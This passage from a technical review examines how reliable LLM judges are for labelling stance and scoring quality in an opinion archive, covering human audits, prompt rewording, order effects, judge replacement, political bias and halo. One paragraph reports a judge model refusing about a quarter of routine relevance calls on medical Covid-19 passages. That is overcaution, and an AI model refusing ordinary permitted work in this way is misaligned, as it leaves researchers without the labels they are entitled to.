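Both audits accepted the designers' categories. An alternative is to find out which views people hold and then check whether the collection represents them. Poole-Dayan and colleagues did this in their benchmark, OvertonBench. They grouped people by their votes on one another's opinions and had them rate how well eight chatbots represented their views. An algorithm chose the number of groups separately for each question.

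That version uses no judge, so its coverage figures contain no judge error. Because new human ratings are expensive, the team also tested whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could predict them on 15 political questions. The team gave the judge a person's written opinion and some of that person's ratings of other responses. The judge's average error was 0.66 points, compared with 0.70 from averaging the person's seven other ratings, so it added little.

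The paper also reports a rank correlation of 0.88 between the human and judge-based scores of the eight chatbots. This is weak evidence for the judge, because the test replaced the human ratings of only one chatbot at a time and kept those of the other seven. Placing the replaced chatbot at random in the ranking would give an average correlation of about 0.84. If all eight are ranked by their predicted scores, the correlation with the human ranking is only about 0.26. The largest error was for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which ranked seventh by people's ratings and first by the judge's.

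The human ranking is also uncertain, because six of the eight chatbots did not differ significantly from the average, so the low correlation doesn't prove that the judge is useless. But the figure of 0.88 is poor support for using the judge in place of people.

Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026) introduced PluralEval in *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*. It uses natural crowd discussions instead of a survey, splits people's responses into claims that don't overlap, and checks how many of them a model's answer covers. Models covered fewer claims when the prompt revealed the user's own belief. Yang, Wenger and So (2026) write in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* that PluralEval relies on a model to judge which groups of claims an answer expresses. The judge's errors can therefore still change the measured coverage, even though people supply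 the views.

*PERSPECTRA* (2026) tested models on three similar tasks, with 500 examples for each: counting the opinions in a text, matching opinions, and checking which side an opinion supports. People beat every model on all three by a clear margin. The models included GPT-4o and QwQ-32B, which are now old, so current judges may do as well as people.

Coverage of people's views should also be compared with what a second group of people would cover, since even they would miss some of the first group's ideas. Yang and colleagues compared model outputs with an equally large set of held-back human responses. Across three creative tasks, the held-back responses covered about 89% of the reference responses, while the models averaged 35% to 47%. The researchers measured closeness with embeddings, but the same comparison would work with human labels. An archive of 200 answers should be compared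 with the number of viewpoints that 200 human answers would cover.

### A new prompt measures something else

The judge in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* rates whether a response includes a person's view, while the original OvertonBench prompt has the judge rate whether the whole response represents it. Under the new prompt, a clear and sufficiently prominent match scores 4, and a diluted or buried match scores 3. Coverage requires an average of 4, so this difference can determine whether a viewpoint counts as covered.

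The judge also changed from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the new prompt contains the person's written opinion but not their ratings of other responses. The earlier validation is therefore weak evidence about the accuracy of the new scores.

A trained 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.428 in this version, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.441. These scores can't be meaningfully compared with the 0.35 to 0.41 that the eight chatbots received from people, because the two sets of scores measure different things. The paper calls its version an adjusted setting, not a replacement. Comparisons within this version are fairer. The same 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.337 when it was only prompted to give several perspectives.

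Both questions are useful for auditing an archive. Each entry normally takes one position, so it makes sense to ask a person whether the whole entry represents their view. The archive as a whole only needs to include that view, so one entry that represents it is enough, however many other entries disagree.

### Designing an audit

Raters should see the question and the answer, but not the judge's label, the quality score or the search method. They also need more choices than the QDAIF raters had. The third label in QDAIF covered any text that fit neither of the other two categories, so a balanced opinion and an irrelevant one could receive the same label. An opinion archive needs "neutral" for answers that weigh both sides and "none" for answers that take no position or miss the question. Value labels also need a "none" option, since some texts appeal to none of the listed values.

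At least two people, and preferably three, should label each answer. The report should then compare the judge with individual raters as well as with their consensus, so that the judge and the raters face the same test. The raters should come from outside the project and, where possible, include people who hold the views in question. Audits of particular groups have few precedents. Wu and Bodhwani found only four eligible studies that measured the range of views against people, and all four treated the population as a whole rather than examining a country or subgroup separately.

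In a small archive, raters can label every elite, which eliminates sampling error. The only remaining uncertainty about which cells the judge filled wrongly comes from disagreement among the raters. Suppose all nine cells of an archive are filled, and three raters unanimously confirm five elites, split on two and reject two. Coverage is then between 56% and 78%, not 100%.

To find positions that the search discarded, auditors can draw a sample for each cell from a log of all the answers. A simple random sample would consist mostly of answers from the fullest cells. But equal samples have to be weighted by the number of answers in each cell. Take a log with 900 answers filed under "for" and 100 under "strongly for", and a sample of 50 from each:

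| Judge's label | Answers in the log | Correct in the sample | Estimated correct in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| for | 900 | 45 of 50 | 810 |
| strongly for | 100 | 25 of 50 | 50 |

The unweighted accuracy is 70%, but the weighted accuracy is 86%. If every mistake is a confusion between these two labels, the log contains about 140 strongly supportive answers, and the judge labelled only 50 of them correctly. An audit of the "strongly for" cell alone would show that half its answers were mislabelled, but it would miss the 90 strongly supportive answers under the other label.

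Small samples leave a lot of uncertainty, even when the judge appears to be right 80% of the time:

| Correct answers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|
| 4 of 5 | 38% to 96% |
| 8 of 10 | 49% to 94% |
| 40 of 50 | 67% to 89% |
| 80 of 100 | 71% to 87% |
| 320 of 400 | 76% to 84% |

A sample of 50 answers gives a rough idea of overall accuracy but little information about any one cell, because each of the nine cells gets only five or six answers. To estimate an accuracy of about 80% to within 10 percentage points in every cell, auditors would need about 60 answers per cell, or about 550 in all. If two people read each answer, that makes about 1,100 annotations. Auditors would need more answers if many were near-copies, because repeated versions of one text provide little new evidence about the judge.

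## Experiments that change the instructions, the order or the judge

A human audit estimates how often a judge's labels are wrong, but not how many would have changed if the researchers had worded the prompt differently, listed the options in another order or used another model. To find that out, they have to hold the text being judged fixed and change one thing at a time. Such experiments can be run without human labels, but then they test only reliability, because a judge can give the same wrong label every time.

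### Rewording the question

Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, gave 25 judges a set of 880 items, each with two differently worded instructions for the same decision. One pair is "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?", both answered yes or no. The judges included Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.7 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, but no OpenAI model. All but one ran at temperature zero.

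A judge may also change its verdict when the prompt stays exactly the same. The team therefore sent each instruction twice and calculated

ΔJSS = JSS(reworded) − JSS(repeated)

The Judge Sensitivity Score (JSS) is the share of items that get the same verdict both times they are judged. When Claude Haiku 4.5 rated the coherence of summaries, it gave the same score to 99.8% of them on an exact repeat and to 79.2% after rewording. Rewording therefore changed about a fifth of the scores (20.6 percentage points) beyond the judge's own noise.

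| Task | Reply | Average ΔJSS |
|---|---|---|
| Rate the coherence of a summary | 1 to 5 | −0.181 |
| Decide whether a statement is true | yes or no | −0.057 |
| Choose the better of two chatbot responses | A or B | −0.045 |
| Choose the more relevant of two passages | A or B | −0.034 |

Models from the same company often share training data and methods, so the team did not count them as independent evidence. On that stricter basis, only the first two losses were clearly larger than 0.02, the smallest loss the team considered important.

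The 1-to-5 rating was the least stable, partly because it offers more options. When the team merged scores of 4 and 5 into "high" and the rest into "low", the average loss fell from 0.181 to 0.074. The median judge gave 24% of the summaries a different score after rewording, including changes due to noise. Most of the changes were by a single point, but in an archive with five stance cells, one point is enough to move an answer to a different cell.

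None of these tasks involves stance, and the coherence results may overstate how much rewording changes stance labels. Even the best judge matched people's exact coherence score on only 45% of summaries, and a judge that always answered "4" would have matched 35%. In *Framing the Narrative*, the panel of judges matched people's exact stance score on 64% of answers. The yes-or-no task is probably a better guide to a choice between "for" and "against". If rewording changed 5.7% of stance labels, about 17 of 300 answers would get a different label. ΔJSS doesn't show the direction of the changes, so those 17 could be spread across several cells or all fall in one that should be empty.

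The experiment also assumes that both instructions in a pair ask the same question. The team checked this with software rules, but no independent person compared the pairs.

### Why a noisy judge can look stable

The subtraction has a weakness that Bellibatlu and colleagues point out themselves. Let pₖ and qₖ be the probabilities that a judge gives a text label k under the two wordings. The verdicts under different wordings match with probability Σ pₖqₖ. Exact repeats match with an average probability of ½(Σ pₖ² + Σ qₖ²). The difference for that text is

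ΔJSS = −½ Σ (pₖ − qₖ)²

Suppose two hypothetical judges label a set of "yes, but" answers either "neutral" or "for". Judge A gives each answer the same label every time it sees the same prompt. It labels every answer neutral at first, and rewording the prompt changes its label on one answer in five. Judge B's label for each answer varies between runs, and rewording lowers its probability of "neutral" from 60% to 40%. Rewording reduces the expected share of neutral labels by 20 percentage points for both judges, but ΔJSS is −0.20 for judge A and only −0.04 for judge B.

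One version of DeepSeek V4 Flash gave the same coherence score on only 63% of exact repeats, even though its ΔJSS of −0.002 looks like near-perfect stability. The team therefore draws no conclusions when a judge gives the same score on less than 90% of exact repeats, and excludes those results from the table's averages. Checking exact repeats first also makes sense when testing a stance prompt.

Some calls produce no verdict. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused about a quarter of the calls in the relevance task, which used medical passages about Covid-19, while Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none. Many of Sonnet's other replies were unusable, and their share was 33% under one wording and 12% under the other. A search can't file an unlabelled answer, so if refusals are more common on sensitive topics, some positions could be missing from the archive even when no answer is mislabelled. The search should therefore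 log refusals separately.

### Rewriting the definitions of the labels

In *MoPrO-SD*, Sabbaghan, Gyawali and colleagues (2026) tested prompts for classifying stance itself. They divided a handwritten prompt into six parts: the task, general guidelines, a definition for each of the three labels, and the output format. A language model then rewrote one part at a time. To improve the definition of "favor", for instance, it used tweets that people had labelled "favor" but it had labelled differently. After each of ten rounds, the software scored the whole prompt on a separate set of tweets. The researchers used the best-scoring version in the final test.

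The most detailed version of the method, which examined each mistake individually, raised macro-F1 in 18 of 20 combinations of model and dataset. The average gain across all 20 was 9.6 points. The table gives macro-F1 for the same tweets about gun control under four prompts.

| Model | Handwritten | With step-by-step reasoning | With three examples | Optimized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 14B | 39.6 | 61.2 | 51.5 | 59.7 |
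| GPT-OSS 20B | 60.3 | 59.8 | 60.6 | 62.1 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 56.2 | 57.6 | 64.1 | 65.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 47.1 | 52.5 | 58.0 | 60.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.9 | 56.3 | 58.1 | 59.0 |

Phi-4's gain of 20 points was the largest in the study. But asking Phi-4 to reason step by step worked slightly better than optimization, so a large part of the gain came from replacing a handwritten prompt that suited the model badly. The best and worst models were 21 points apart with the handwritten prompt and only 6 points apart with the optimized ones. If a test uses one prompt for every model, a model can therefore score badly because the prompt doesn't suit it, even if it is a good judge.

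Asking for reasoning raised the score in 17 of the 20 combinations. This supports the suspicion that the output format, not the reasoning, caused the sharp falls Beck and colleagues reported.

Unlike the rewording in *JudgeSense*, optimization can change the definition of "favor" and therefore which texts count as support. A higher score means that the labels are closer to those of one group of annotators, but someone still has to decide whether the new definition suits an archive. The method also needs labelled texts, which a search on a new question doesn't have at the start. For the study's new vaccine dataset, Sabbaghan and colleagues used 500 labelled tweets to find mistakes and another 500 to choose between prompts.

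### Adding examples to the prompt

Adding three labelled examples to the handwritten prompt raised macro-F1 in 19 of the 20 combinations. An earlier experiment in *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* seems to show the opposite. Its judge placed stories about a spy and a politician on a scale from horror to romance. Without examples, the judge agreed with people on 80% of labels. With two, four and eight examples, agreement was 50%, 67% and 57%.

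Those figures come from separate searches, each guided by its own judge's labels and scores, so the stories differed too. In the searches with examples, raters labelled fewer of the stories as romance, the genre on which people and the judge disagreed most. The lower agreement could therefore be due to worse judging, harder stories or both.

The samples were also small. The percentages are consistent with about 30 human labels per condition, which would give 95% confidence intervals of roughly 63% to 90% without examples and 49% to 81% with four examples. People rated the stories' quality at an average of 3.4 out of 5 without examples and 4.0 with eight examples, so a researcher who looked only at quality would have chosen the prompt with less reliable labels.

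The tweet results are better evidence that examples can help, because each prompt was tested on the same tweets. But the choice of examples matters. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B decide whether answers to questions about videos matched a reference answer. They changed the four examples in the judge's prompt but used the same 200 answers from each of two datasets.

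| "Yes" verdicts among the four examples | Accepted, first dataset | Accepted, second dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.0% | 64.0% |
| 2 | 55.5% | 61.5% |
| 2, with different examples | 55.0% | 66.0% |
| 3 | 86.0% | 83.0% |
| Human consensus | 56.5% | 63.5% |

With three "yes" examples, the judge's acceptance rate was 29.5 percentage points higher than the human rate in the first dataset and 19.5 points higher in the second. In the first dataset, it accepted 66 of the 87 answers that people had rejected. With three "no" examples, its acceptance rate stayed close to the human rate.

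Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already leaned towards "yes", so examples in the same direction had a strong effect and opposite ones had little. Their figures give this little support, since with balanced examples the judge accepted about as many answers as people did. They also tested only one set of examples skewed in each direction, and the set with three "yes" verdicts contained a different mix of questions, so something else about those four examples could have caused part of the jump in acceptance. The asymmetry is therefore much less certain than the finding that a few examples can change a small judge's acceptance rate by 20 points or more.

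That experiment didn't involve labelling stance, but a prompt with three "for" examples and one "against" could obviously lead the judge to put too many answers under "for". Including each label equally often is an easy precaution, though for ten values it takes at least ten examples. It doesn't make the judge accurate, as kappa between this judge and people was never higher than 0.36, even with balanced examples.

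### Changing the rating scale

When a judge rates stance on a numerical scale, its designer must choose the range. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Twelve graduate students and six models scored 150 items on each scale and could give fractional scores. The table shows the agreement between the average human score and the average model score, measured by intraclass correlation. Unlike Pearson correlation, this measure falls if one side consistently gives higher scores.

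| Items | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six sets | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| Moral choices | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| Similarity of two sentences | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| Chatbot responses | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |

The 0–5 scale did best overall, but its lead over 0–100 was small and each set had only 25 items. The human raters also changed scales along with the models, so they may have caused some of the differences. Agreement among the six male raters was 0.904 on the 0–5 scale and 0.836 on the 0–10 scale. The results are therefore weak evidence that any one range is better for judging stance, which was not among the tasks.

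A larger test, without human raters, compared each model's scores for the same items on the three scales. With the scores converted to a common range, agreement averaged 0.958 for moral choices and 0.740 for chatbot responses, but was only 0.479 for Mistral 7B on chatbot responses. The models ran at temperature one, and the comparison didn't subtract how much their scores vary when the same prompt is repeated, so some of the inconsistency is probably random variation.

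Small inconsistencies matter when a score falls near the border between two categories. Suppose an archive divides its stance scale into equal thirds. If a judge gives an answer 3.4 out of 5, or 0.68 of the range, the answer is classed as "for". If the same judge gives it 6.5 out of 10, or 0.65, it is classed as "neutral". A finer scale doesn't solve this, especially if the judge mostly uses a few round numbers.

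### Four kinds of order

Researchers use "order effect" for several different things, and only some of them can affect an answer that the judge files alone.

| What changes place | Example | Can it affect one answer filed alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | "for, against or neutral" becomes "neutral, against or for" | Yes |
| Poles | the prompt describes opposition before support | Yes, if the judge places answers between two ends |
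| Examples | the "against" example comes last | Yes, if the prompt has examples |
| Candidate texts | answer 2 comes before answer 1 | No |

Wang, Thebaud and colleagues (2026), in *StanceBench*, tested whether a judge's labels depend on which pole of a dimension is described first. They use "stance" to mean a speaker's attitude to another person, such as warmth or honesty, rather than a position on an issue. Five models judged recordings of conversations on nine dimensions of stance. Each model labelled every segment twice, once with the positive pole described first and once with the negative pole first.

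Reversing the order in which the poles were described changed between 1% and 29% of the labels, depending on the judge and the dimension. Qwen2.5-Omni changed 1% of its labels for assertiveness but 22% for whether a speaker stayed calm in a conflict. OpenAI's gpt-audio changed 18% for dominance. Granite, which worked from transcripts, changed 29% for honesty. It separated honest from manipulative roles no better than chance, so it probably had little evidence for either label, and the order of the descriptions could affect its choice.

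A stance in text is often clearer than honesty in a voice, so the rates for an opinion archive may be lower than these. But labels for ambiguous answers such as "yes, but" could change as often as those for the harder recordings. A low rate doesn't prove that a judge is accurate. Qwen changed only 1% of its labels for attentiveness, but no judge's scores on that dimension had a correlation above 0.40 with people's.

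Wang and colleagues averaged the two judgments, weighting each by the judge's stated confidence, and excluded conversations in which more than 20% of the segments changed label. Both steps would have side effects in an archive. If a judge calls an answer "for" under one order and "against" under the other, with equal confidence, the average is zero and the answer goes in the neutral cell with answers that really are balanced. Excluding it would remove an unclear answer that people might have been able to classify.

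When researchers reverse a scale, they also have to convert the replies before comparing them. An earlier version of *JudgeSense*, since withdrawn, included a prompt that asked whether a text contained errors. A "no" to this prompt meant that the text was accurate, as a "yes" did under the other prompts. Judges that answered both correctly therefore appeared to contradict themselves. The apparent rate of changed verdicts was almost identical for every judge, which helped the team recognize that the prompt was at fault.

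Researchers can't easily separate the effect of the examples' order from the effect of their content unless they rearrange the same examples. Ahmad and colleagues kept the order fixed for this reason. They cite research from 2022 in which rearranging the examples changed a model's accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. Current models may be less sensitive, but a designer can test this by labelling just a few hundred answers with the examples in two or three orders.

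Position bias, the best-known order effect, is a judge's tendency to favour one of two candidate responses because it comes first or second. Norman and colleagues found that a judge with this bias can still be highly consistent when the order stays the same. A large study cited in *JudgeSense* found the bias strongest when the two candidates were close in quality.

Position bias can affect which answer becomes the elite if the search compares each new answer directly with the current elite. Suppose the current elite always comes first, and the judge picks the first of two equally good answers 70% of the time. A new answer of equal quality then replaces the elite in only 30% of comparisons, so answers found early tend to stay in the archive. Position bias can't affect the stance label of an answer that the judge reads on its own, but order can matter if the search saves money by putting many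 answers into one prompt, because the judge then reads most answers after others.

The order of the labels needs a similar test. If a prompt always lists "for" first, any bias the judge has toward the first label recurs on every run, and only changing the order can reveal it. Neither *JudgeSense* nor *StanceBench* reordered a list of three stances.

### Replacing the judge

The judge that places answers in the archive may change during a long search, because the provider retires the model or the researchers switch to a better one. If the search continues with the same archive, the archive will contain answers placed by two different judges.

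Suppose that every answer the search has found has the form "yes, but", and that the old judge always labels such answers "neutral" and the new one always "for".

| Judge used | Neutral cell | "For" cell | "Against" cell | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old judge throughout | filled | empty | empty | 1 of 3 |
| New judge throughout | empty | filled | empty | 1 of 3 |
| Old judge, then new judge | filled | filled | empty | 2 of 3 |

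Coverage doubles although the answers are no more varied than before. Both filled cells contain the same position, classified under two definitions of "neutral". Each judge is perfectly consistent with itself, so rerunning either one would not reveal the difference in definitions. If each elite has a quality score of 0.7, the QD score also doubles, from 0.7 to 1.4.

Changing the judge can also make old and new quality scores incomparable. If the new judge is stricter by 0.1, an answer that the old judge would have scored at 0.95 gets 0.85 and can't replace an elite that the old judge scored at 0.90, even though either judge would prefer the new answer. If the new judge is more lenient, weaker answers can replace better ones. Such differences in severity can be large, as they were among Sunkavalli's essay judges.

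Two equally accurate judges can still label many answers differently. If each matches human labels on 80% of answers, they can disagree with each other on as many as 40%, because each may be wrong on a different 20%. Separate validation scores would not reveal this disagreement, so researchers need to compare the two judges' labels for the same answers.

An upgrade can also improve one kind of reliability and worsen another. In *JudgeSense*, Gemini 2.5 Flash kept the same coherence score for 69% of summaries when the instructions were reworded, and Gemini 3.7 Flash did so for 84%. But when the instructions were repeated exactly, the older model kept its score for 98.6% of summaries and the newer one for 90.2%. These figures measure each model's agreement with itself, not how often the two versions agreed with each other.

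A prompt that works well for one model may work badly for another, as the handwritten gun-control prompt did. The new judge therefore needs its own validation before it classifies any responses, even if the prompt stays the same.

The same model can give different scores when the software around it changes. Bellibatlu and colleagues called Claude Haiku 4.5 directly and then through an agent system, which sent items in batches of 50 and did not let them set the temperature. The share of coherence scores that stayed the same on an exact repeat fell from 99.8% to 68.4%. Agreement after rewording fell less, from 79.2% to 56.0%, so ΔJSS shrank from −0.206 to −0.124, which on its own would look like an improvement. The experiment doesn't show whether the batches, the temperature or something else caused the drop.

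Bellibatlu and colleagues warn that a provider could update a judge model without announcing it, and they saved the model name returned with each call. Two of their 25 judges ran under names ending in "latest", which a provider can redirect to a newer version. Researchers could also check for changes by having the judge relabel a small, fixed set of answers every day of a long search. A sudden rise in changed labels would suggest a new version or a change in how the provider runs the model.

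When a judge changes, it is safest to relabel and rescore every answer in the search log with the new version and rebuild the archive. Relabelling only the elites takes fewer judgments, but it can't recover discarded answers. For the log of 1,000 answers in the audit example, the full job takes 1,000 stance judgments and 1,000 quality scores. This makes the final archive consistent, but the old judge will still have influenced the search, because its elites were the parents of many later answers.

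## Experiments on whether quality and stance are judged separately

The archive can contain errors if an answer's stance affects the quality score a judge gives it, or if the answer's quality, tone or source affects its stance label.

A judge does limited harm if it shifts the quality score by the same amount for every answer with a given stance. Suppose it takes 0.1 off every answer that opposes car-free streets. Answers compete only within their own cell, so the same answer still wins the "against" cell. But the QD score falls by 0.1 for each "against" cell, and a reader who compares the elites' scores would conclude that opponents have worse arguments. A minimum quality score could also keep the cell empty.

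An uneven penalty also changes which answer wins a cell. Suppose a blunt answer against car-free streets deserves a score of 0.9 but loses 0.2 for its stance, while a hedged one deserves 0.8 and loses 0.05. The hedged answer wins by 0.75 to 0.70, so the cell keeps a weaker case for its position. If an archive has cells for values but not for stances, even a uniform penalty changes which answers win, because answers for and against the proposal compete for the same cells.

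Influence in the other direction leads judges to misclassify answers. If a judge mistakes anger for opposition, it will classify "I'm sick of burying neighbours. Get the cars out!" as "against", and that answer may then outrank the ones that belong in that category.

### Stance and the quality score

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, tested reward models for the first kind of influence. Reward models score texts by how much people are likely to prefer them, and developers use the scores to train chatbots. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote 13,855 pairs of statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning on the same topic, and was told to keep their style and length similar. Three open reward models each gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average.

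The team then trained new reward models to score true statements higher than false ones, using four sets of facts and three sizes of model. Before training, the team removed political examples, which made up about 2% of one set and less than 1% of the others. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the left-leaning statements again scored higher.

The lean varied by topic. According to the published regression coefficients, the three original models scored the left-leaning side about 1.4 points higher on climate change and the right-leaning side about 0.1 points higher on taxes, on the models' own scale. The models trained on facts favoured the left most strongly on labour unions and the right most strongly on the death penalty. A judge's average political lean is therefore a poor guide to how it will treat the two sides of one question.

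The paired statements may also have differed in more than stance. To check for differences in style, Fulay and colleagues trained a simple model based only on three-word sequences. It showed a similar lean on one of the four sets of facts but no clear pattern on the other three, so simple differences in wording probably explain little of the result. This check didn't cover the three original reward models.

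Accuracy is harder to rule out. Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, argues that training a model to be honest and harmless must make it lean left. For example, an honest model will reject climate-change denial, which is more common on the far right. Hagendorff adds that developers' guidelines emphasise avoiding harm and treating people fairly, but not loyalty, authority or tradition. Honesty could explain part of the gap on climate change, and false claims should get lower scores in an archive. It explains less of the gap on labour unions, where much of the disagreement is about values. The emphasis in developers' guidelines suggests that cells for tradition or conformity might get lower scores than they deserve, but the essay does not measure this.

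The apparent lean also depends on how researchers measure it. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Yang (2025) had seven open reward models score the possible answers to 493 survey questions, then turned each model's scores into a distribution over the answers and compared it with the answers of 60 groups of Americans. The seven included UltraRM and an OpenAssistant model, two of the three that had favoured left-leaning statements. Yet the models were closest to people from the South with less formal education, a group not known for left-wing views.

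The two results can both be right, because a model's answers can be distributed much like a group's without favoring that group's side. If a model gives similar scores to every option, its distribution is nearly flat and will be closest to that of the most divided group. That would also fit Yang's finding that the models were further from people with more extreme ideologies. For an archive, the paired statements are the more relevant test, because the search compares the scores of individual texts.

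*Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) tested prompted judges rather than reward models like these, which is closer to how a search scores answers. Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, wrote answers of up to 100 words for both sides of questions on which people disagree. A second copy of each model checked that every answer stuck to its side, and a third scored each answer from 0 to 10 for qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth. On controversial questions, the models gave both sides the same score less often than they stayed neutral when answering the questions themselves.

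This is weak evidence of political bias. A judge that scores two answers 8 and 7 counts as taking a side, even if the difference is random or one answer is better. The study doesn't report whether the judges favoured the left or the right, and its models are old. In the transcripts, the judges often called a tie when both sides argued well, which is what an archive needs.

Newer models still lean left in their own answers. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and four other models all scored left of centre on the Political Compass Test, a 62-item questionnaire. Their scores moved right when the prompt described the person asking as a conservative Republican. These results don't show that current judges are biased, because a model whose own answers lean one way can still score good opposing arguments fairly. But they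 are a good reason to leave any description of the person searching out of the judge's prompt.

### Source, tone and the stance label

*Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (Vallejo Vera and Driggers, 2024) provides the clearest evidence that a source can change a stance label. Four models, two from OpenAI and two from Meta, labelled 200 statements from Austrian party manifestos as positive, neutral or negative towards immigration. Each model saw every statement five times, once without a party name and once under each of four parties' names. Only the party name changed, so a sentence that began "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy" could become "We Greens stand for...".

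| Party named | Change in "positive" labels | Change in "negative" labels |
|---|---|---|
| Greens (left) | +13.9 points | −10.9 points |
| Social Democrats (centre-left) | +6.7 points | −5.6 points |
| Freedom Party (far right) | −15.9 points | +17.2 points |

The name of the centre-right People's Party had a smaller effect, shifting judgments towards "negative". The study repeated a 2018 experiment in which ten human coders had reacted only to the names of the Greens and the Freedom Party.

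Vallejo Vera and Driggers conclude that party names affect models more than people. They estimate that the Greens' name raised the probability of a "positive" label by 45.6 percentage points for models and 22 for people. The 45.6 is much larger than the 13.9 in the table because it is the estimate for a statement of average content, which the models would usually call neutral. The 13.9 is an average over all the statements, including many whose stance is obvious, so it is a better guide to how many labels would change in a collection.

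Using the party's name is sometimes reasonable, because a phrase like "modern and objective" reveals little about immigration and a reader who knows the speaker can infer the rest. But an archive should file an answer by its stated position. If a search involves prompting a model to write as different kinds of people, some answers could begin "As a shopkeeper" or "As a Green voter", and a judge might label the speaker instead of the argument.

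A more recent study, *Poli-Bias* (2026), found a much weaker effect of names. Claude Opus 4.5 compared pairs of responses about international conflicts and scored them for bias. Hiding which countries were involved had only a minor effect on the scores. However, the judge was looking for inconsistent treatment and was instructed to quote both responses as evidence. A judge that simply picks a stance label may rely more on names.

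Tone can also mislead a judge. *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (2026) compares how the sentiment of news articles affects the ideology people and models see in them. On partisan topics, sentiment shifted the judgments of people and models in the same direction wherever the effect was significant for all of them. On election coverage, the results suggest that models without task-specific training relied on surface cues that people ignored. Training on human labels reduced this reliance. The paper warns that a model relying on such cues will fail on articles whose tone suggests a different stance from the one they take, a mismatch also found in the angry answer about burying neighbours.

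Even a text without an obvious cue may not score in the middle of the scale. The three judges in *PoliticsBench* (2026) came from different companies and had different political leanings. On a scale where positive scores mean left, they gave a left-leaning response an average of 50.1, a right-leaning one −62.3 and a balanced one 15.5. Their scores for the balanced response were close together, so averaging them wouldn't have brought the result to zero. With only one balanced text, it's unclear whether the judges were biased or the text leaned slightly left.

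### Halo

Halo is the tendency of an overall impression to affect scores on dimensions that are meant to be separate. Correlated scores don't prove halo, because good qualities often occur together. Researchers have mostly studied halo among different aspects of quality, but the same mechanism could link judgments of quality to judgments of stance.

Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, had four judges score chatbot responses for correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then give an overall verdict. The rank correlations between most of these criteria were above 0.93. Some of this correlation reflects a real relationship, since a correct response is more likely to be complete, but correlations this high suggest that the judges barely distinguished the criteria.

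The criteria also left much of the variance in the overall verdict unexplained: 26% for GPT-4o-mini and as much as 90% for DeepSeek-R1-32B. The unexplained variance could be noise or could come from something the criteria don't mention. In an opinion archive, that could include agreement with the judge's own view, which is a reason to define quality narrowly.

Sunkavalli's essay study separated halo from real correlation by first accounting for each essay's overall quality, each judge's severity and the difficulty of each criterion. Judges who scored Portuguese essays seemed to show more halo than trained people who scored English ones. But when the judges scored the same English essays on the same traits as the people, the result reversed:

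| Essay set | Judges' median halo | Two trained raters |
|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

No judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone rater in either set. Sunkavalli still considers the question unresolved, because the second comparison was added after the first result was known. The estimates also depend heavily on the method, as the same people's halo ranged from 0 to 0.26 when the analysis left the judges out. So there is no credible evidence that judges show more halo than trained people, but halo as large as people's can still harm an archive.

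Scoring each criterion in a separate call roughly halved the median halo across six cheap models, from 0.31 to 0.16, and reduced it in five of them. This test was exploratory, but it supports separate scoring as an inexpensive precaution, which *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* already took by using different prompts for quality and sentiment.

Separate calls don't guarantee independent scores, however. Li and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text*, looked at texts that people had scored on several dimensions, such as the relevance and fluency of a summary. For each dimension, they split the texts into two halves. In one half, the human score was similar to the text's scores on the other dimensions, and in the other half it was very different. Both halves had the same mix of scores on the dimension being tested. They then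 calculated

CorrGap = |r(similar) − r(different)|

where r is the correlation between the judge's scores and people's. If a judge lets fluency affect its score for relevance, it will do worse on fluent but irrelevant summaries, and the gap will grow.

Every judge tested had a significant gap on at least one dimension under most scoring methods. GPT-5.4 mini was the most accurate, but its gap was significant on all four dimensions of news summaries. Larger models were generally more accurate but not more independent. The table shows the average gap, multiplied by 100, under four ways of prompting.

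| Model | Separate calls | Separate calls, told to ignore other dimensions | One call for all dimensions | Separate calls, irrelevant reasoning removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.3 | 18.6 | 18.9 | 16.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 16.1 | 16.3 | 15.2 | 14.2 |
| Qwen3 32B | 16.4 | 16.1 | 20.5 | 13.9 |

Separate calls clearly helped only Qwen, and telling the judges to ignore other dimensions made almost no difference. The last column shows the paper's own method, in which the model deletes irrelevant points from its written reasoning and then scores the text again. This reduced the gap for all three models, but only by about two points. Halo accounts for only part of the remaining gap, since even a fact-checking method that should hardly depend on style had gaps of 5 to 6 points.

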